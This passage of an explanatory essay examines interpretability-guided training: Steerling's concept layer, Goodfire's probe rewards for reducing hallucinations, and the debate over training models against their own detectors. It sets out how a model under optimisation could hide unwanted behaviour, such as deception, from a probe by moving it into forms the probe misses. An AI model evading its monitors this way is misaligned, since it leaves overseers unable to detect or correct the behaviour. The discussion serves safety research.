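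Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, scored between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of benchmarks and beat only one of five competitors. The concept layer may explain little of the gap, because the models learned from different data and an unsuitable training schedule had also hurt Steerling's knowledge.

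Removing the residual from a smaller model raised the loss substantially and cut accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from about 36 to 31 per cent (guessing would give 25). The researchers kept the residual, so some of the model's ability depends on a channel with no known meaning. In the final base version, concepts account for 88 per cent of the contributions to a word's score, ignoring their signs. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so a user may be able to understand much less than 88 per cent.

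Guide Labs also reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced such outputs from 80 to 29 per cent. The figures come from *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that the company has since updated and that does not describe the test.

### Choosing what an example teaches

The interpretability company Goodfire takes a different approach, which it calls intentional design. It uses interpretability tools to examine what each training example would teach a model, then tries to have the model learn only the wanted part. It does this without fixing a list of concepts before training.

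Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve a model's arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, the company first uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activity. It then calculates, for each feature $i$,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(v_i\cdot g_t).$$

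Here $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_{i,t}$ is its activity at word $t$ of a text with $T$ words, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which gives the change in activity that would alter the loss fastest. A large $c_i$, positive or negative, suggests that the text would affect that feature strongly. An engineer could then choose to teach the model the arithmetic in the text without the pirate style.

Simply deleting the pirate-style directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns to produce that style another way. Goodfire concludes that designers should avoid training against what the model would learn from the data. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist but gives no measurements for them.

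The company's first detailed demonstration is simpler. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, in three steps:

1. Two probes find factual claims in the model's answer and flag the ones that are probably false.
2. For each flagged claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
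3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers trained the probes on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. The probes then replaced Gemini as the source of rewards. They cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps, while Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

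The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, while 13 came directly from the corrections and 35 from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of the 35-point effect didn't need the new training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the same work, reports that inserting corrections from the original model gave a reduction of 24.9 points.

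The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not just become more cautious. Gemini both supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final answers, so a consistent error in its judgments could affect both. The researchers also checked samples by hand.

### Training a model against its detector

Some AI safety writers warn against using a probe's score as a reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its internal method or on the technique they use to inspect that method.

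They reason that a model can lower a detector's score either by stopping the unwanted behaviour or by keeping it and representing it in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, so if the second is easier, the developer ends up with the same behaviour and can no longer detect it.

The second way can be very easy with a linear probe. If the designer adds the probe's score to the loss, training pushes the model's activity directly against the probe's direction. The probe's reading then changes whether or not that direction affects what the model does, as in Alam's steering test.

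In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a small language model trained on an arithmetic puzzle. A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

Steerling's concept loss is less exposed to this problem because it trains the concepts to match labels made beforehand, which the model can't influence. But Madsen and colleagues suggest that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses to make decisions. If a developer rewarded a low value for a "deception" concept, the model might move the same information into the unnamed concepts or the residual.

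### Whether training can alter what the detector reads

Byrnes accepts the objection for ordinary language models but argues it doesn't apply to every design. The argument starts from human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read a belief and turn it into a reward signal. But people don't usually escape the feeling by losing the belief.

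Byrnes argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to rewards. The signal read from a belief therefore doesn't directly alter that belief. But in a language model, the same training can change both what the model represents and what it does.

About a week after publishing the essay, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system has two possible plans for deceiving someone, and only one triggers the detector. The reward wouldn't directly create the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make the system more likely to use it again. The system could also reach such a plan gradually, through partly successful ones. Byrnes still considers the separated design less obviously doomed, but the correction means that separation makes evasion harder without preventing it.

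Goodfire's experiment used a similar separation. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's output. Changes to the trained model's internal activity could therefore affect the score only by changing that output. After training, they also ran the probes on the trained model itself and used them to choose the best of 32 possible corrections. The probes worked as well there as on the frozen copy, so training had not made the model's activity unreadable with the probes.

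This is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy treats as true. Byrnes's correction applies here too, because the reward would reinforce any such statement the model happened to produce. Prasad and colleagues trained for 360 steps and accept that more training might change the result. Goodfire calls the finding "only a first data point".

Goodfire's other answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, while slower and more thorough ones would be used to examine the finished model. The company admits that this is still hypothetical. It also notes that many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks store information, so training that makes one tool unreliable might do the same to others.

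### Measured speed and a detector's opinion

This debate has been about language models and brains, and applying it to physical-world models is an inference from the arguments above rather than a published result.

Suppose that a network controlling a car has an internal variable $s$ for its speed, and that a wheel sensor records the true speed $v$. A designer could add either of these terms to the loss:

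$$L_{\text{measured}} = (s-v)^2, \qquad L_{\text{detector}} = d(z).$$

The second term uses a learned detector $d$ that gives the latent state $z$ a high score when the car seems to be planning something reckless. Training can lower that score by changing $z$ until $d$ no longer detects the plan. It can't lower the first term that way, because the network can't change what the sensor recorded. Training can reduce that error only by making $s$ closer to $v$.

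The two differ in where the correct answer comes from, not in the network's design. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes agrees that a probe and an extra output trained alongside a model are two ways of thinking about the same thing. Goodfire's probes are a middle case, since many factual claims have an answer outside the model. The researchers used probes because looking up every answer would have cost about ninety times as much, whereas a wheel sensor provides its answer at almost no cost.

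An engineer can also repeat the measurement with another instrument. If a sensor reads 3 per cent too high, the network will learn the same error and show 20.6 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. Timing the car over a marked 100 metres would reveal the mistake, but there is no equivalent instrument for checking a language model's honesty.

However, a designer can turn a measured variable back into something like a detector by penalising the reading. Suppose that the network is learning from recorded drives, and the designer tries to encourage slower driving by adding $\lambda s$ to the loss. The recorded speeds can't change, so training minimises

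$$(s-v)^2 + \lambda s, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = v - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the reading is 2 m/s too low at every speed, and the car is no slower. Penalising the measured speed while the car is driving would be better. If only the network's reading is available, the designer could let the penalty train the controller but not the part that estimates speed. Byrnes recommends this separation, and the correction applies to it as well. If glare from the sun sometimes made the reading too low, the penalty could teach the controller to prefer driving towards the sun.

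Many useful safety checks do not use a measuring instrument. For example, the filter that stopped a robot arm from spilling sweets used a score learned from people's labels. Training a controller to satisfy such a score would be optimising against a detector, even though a spill is a physical event. The designer could still find out whether the controller had scored well but spilled the sweets, because a person can look at the table afterwards.

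Training a variable to match a measurement also doesn't make the network use that variable, as Tan and colleagues found with mass. A car's network could store an accurate speed to satisfy the loss but base its braking on something else, unless the designer passes every forecast through the named variable.

An accurate speed also would not explain why a car was driving fast. No sensor measures a goal, so a designer who wanted to find or remove a goal inside the network would probably have to rely on a learned detector. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's objection would then apply in full.
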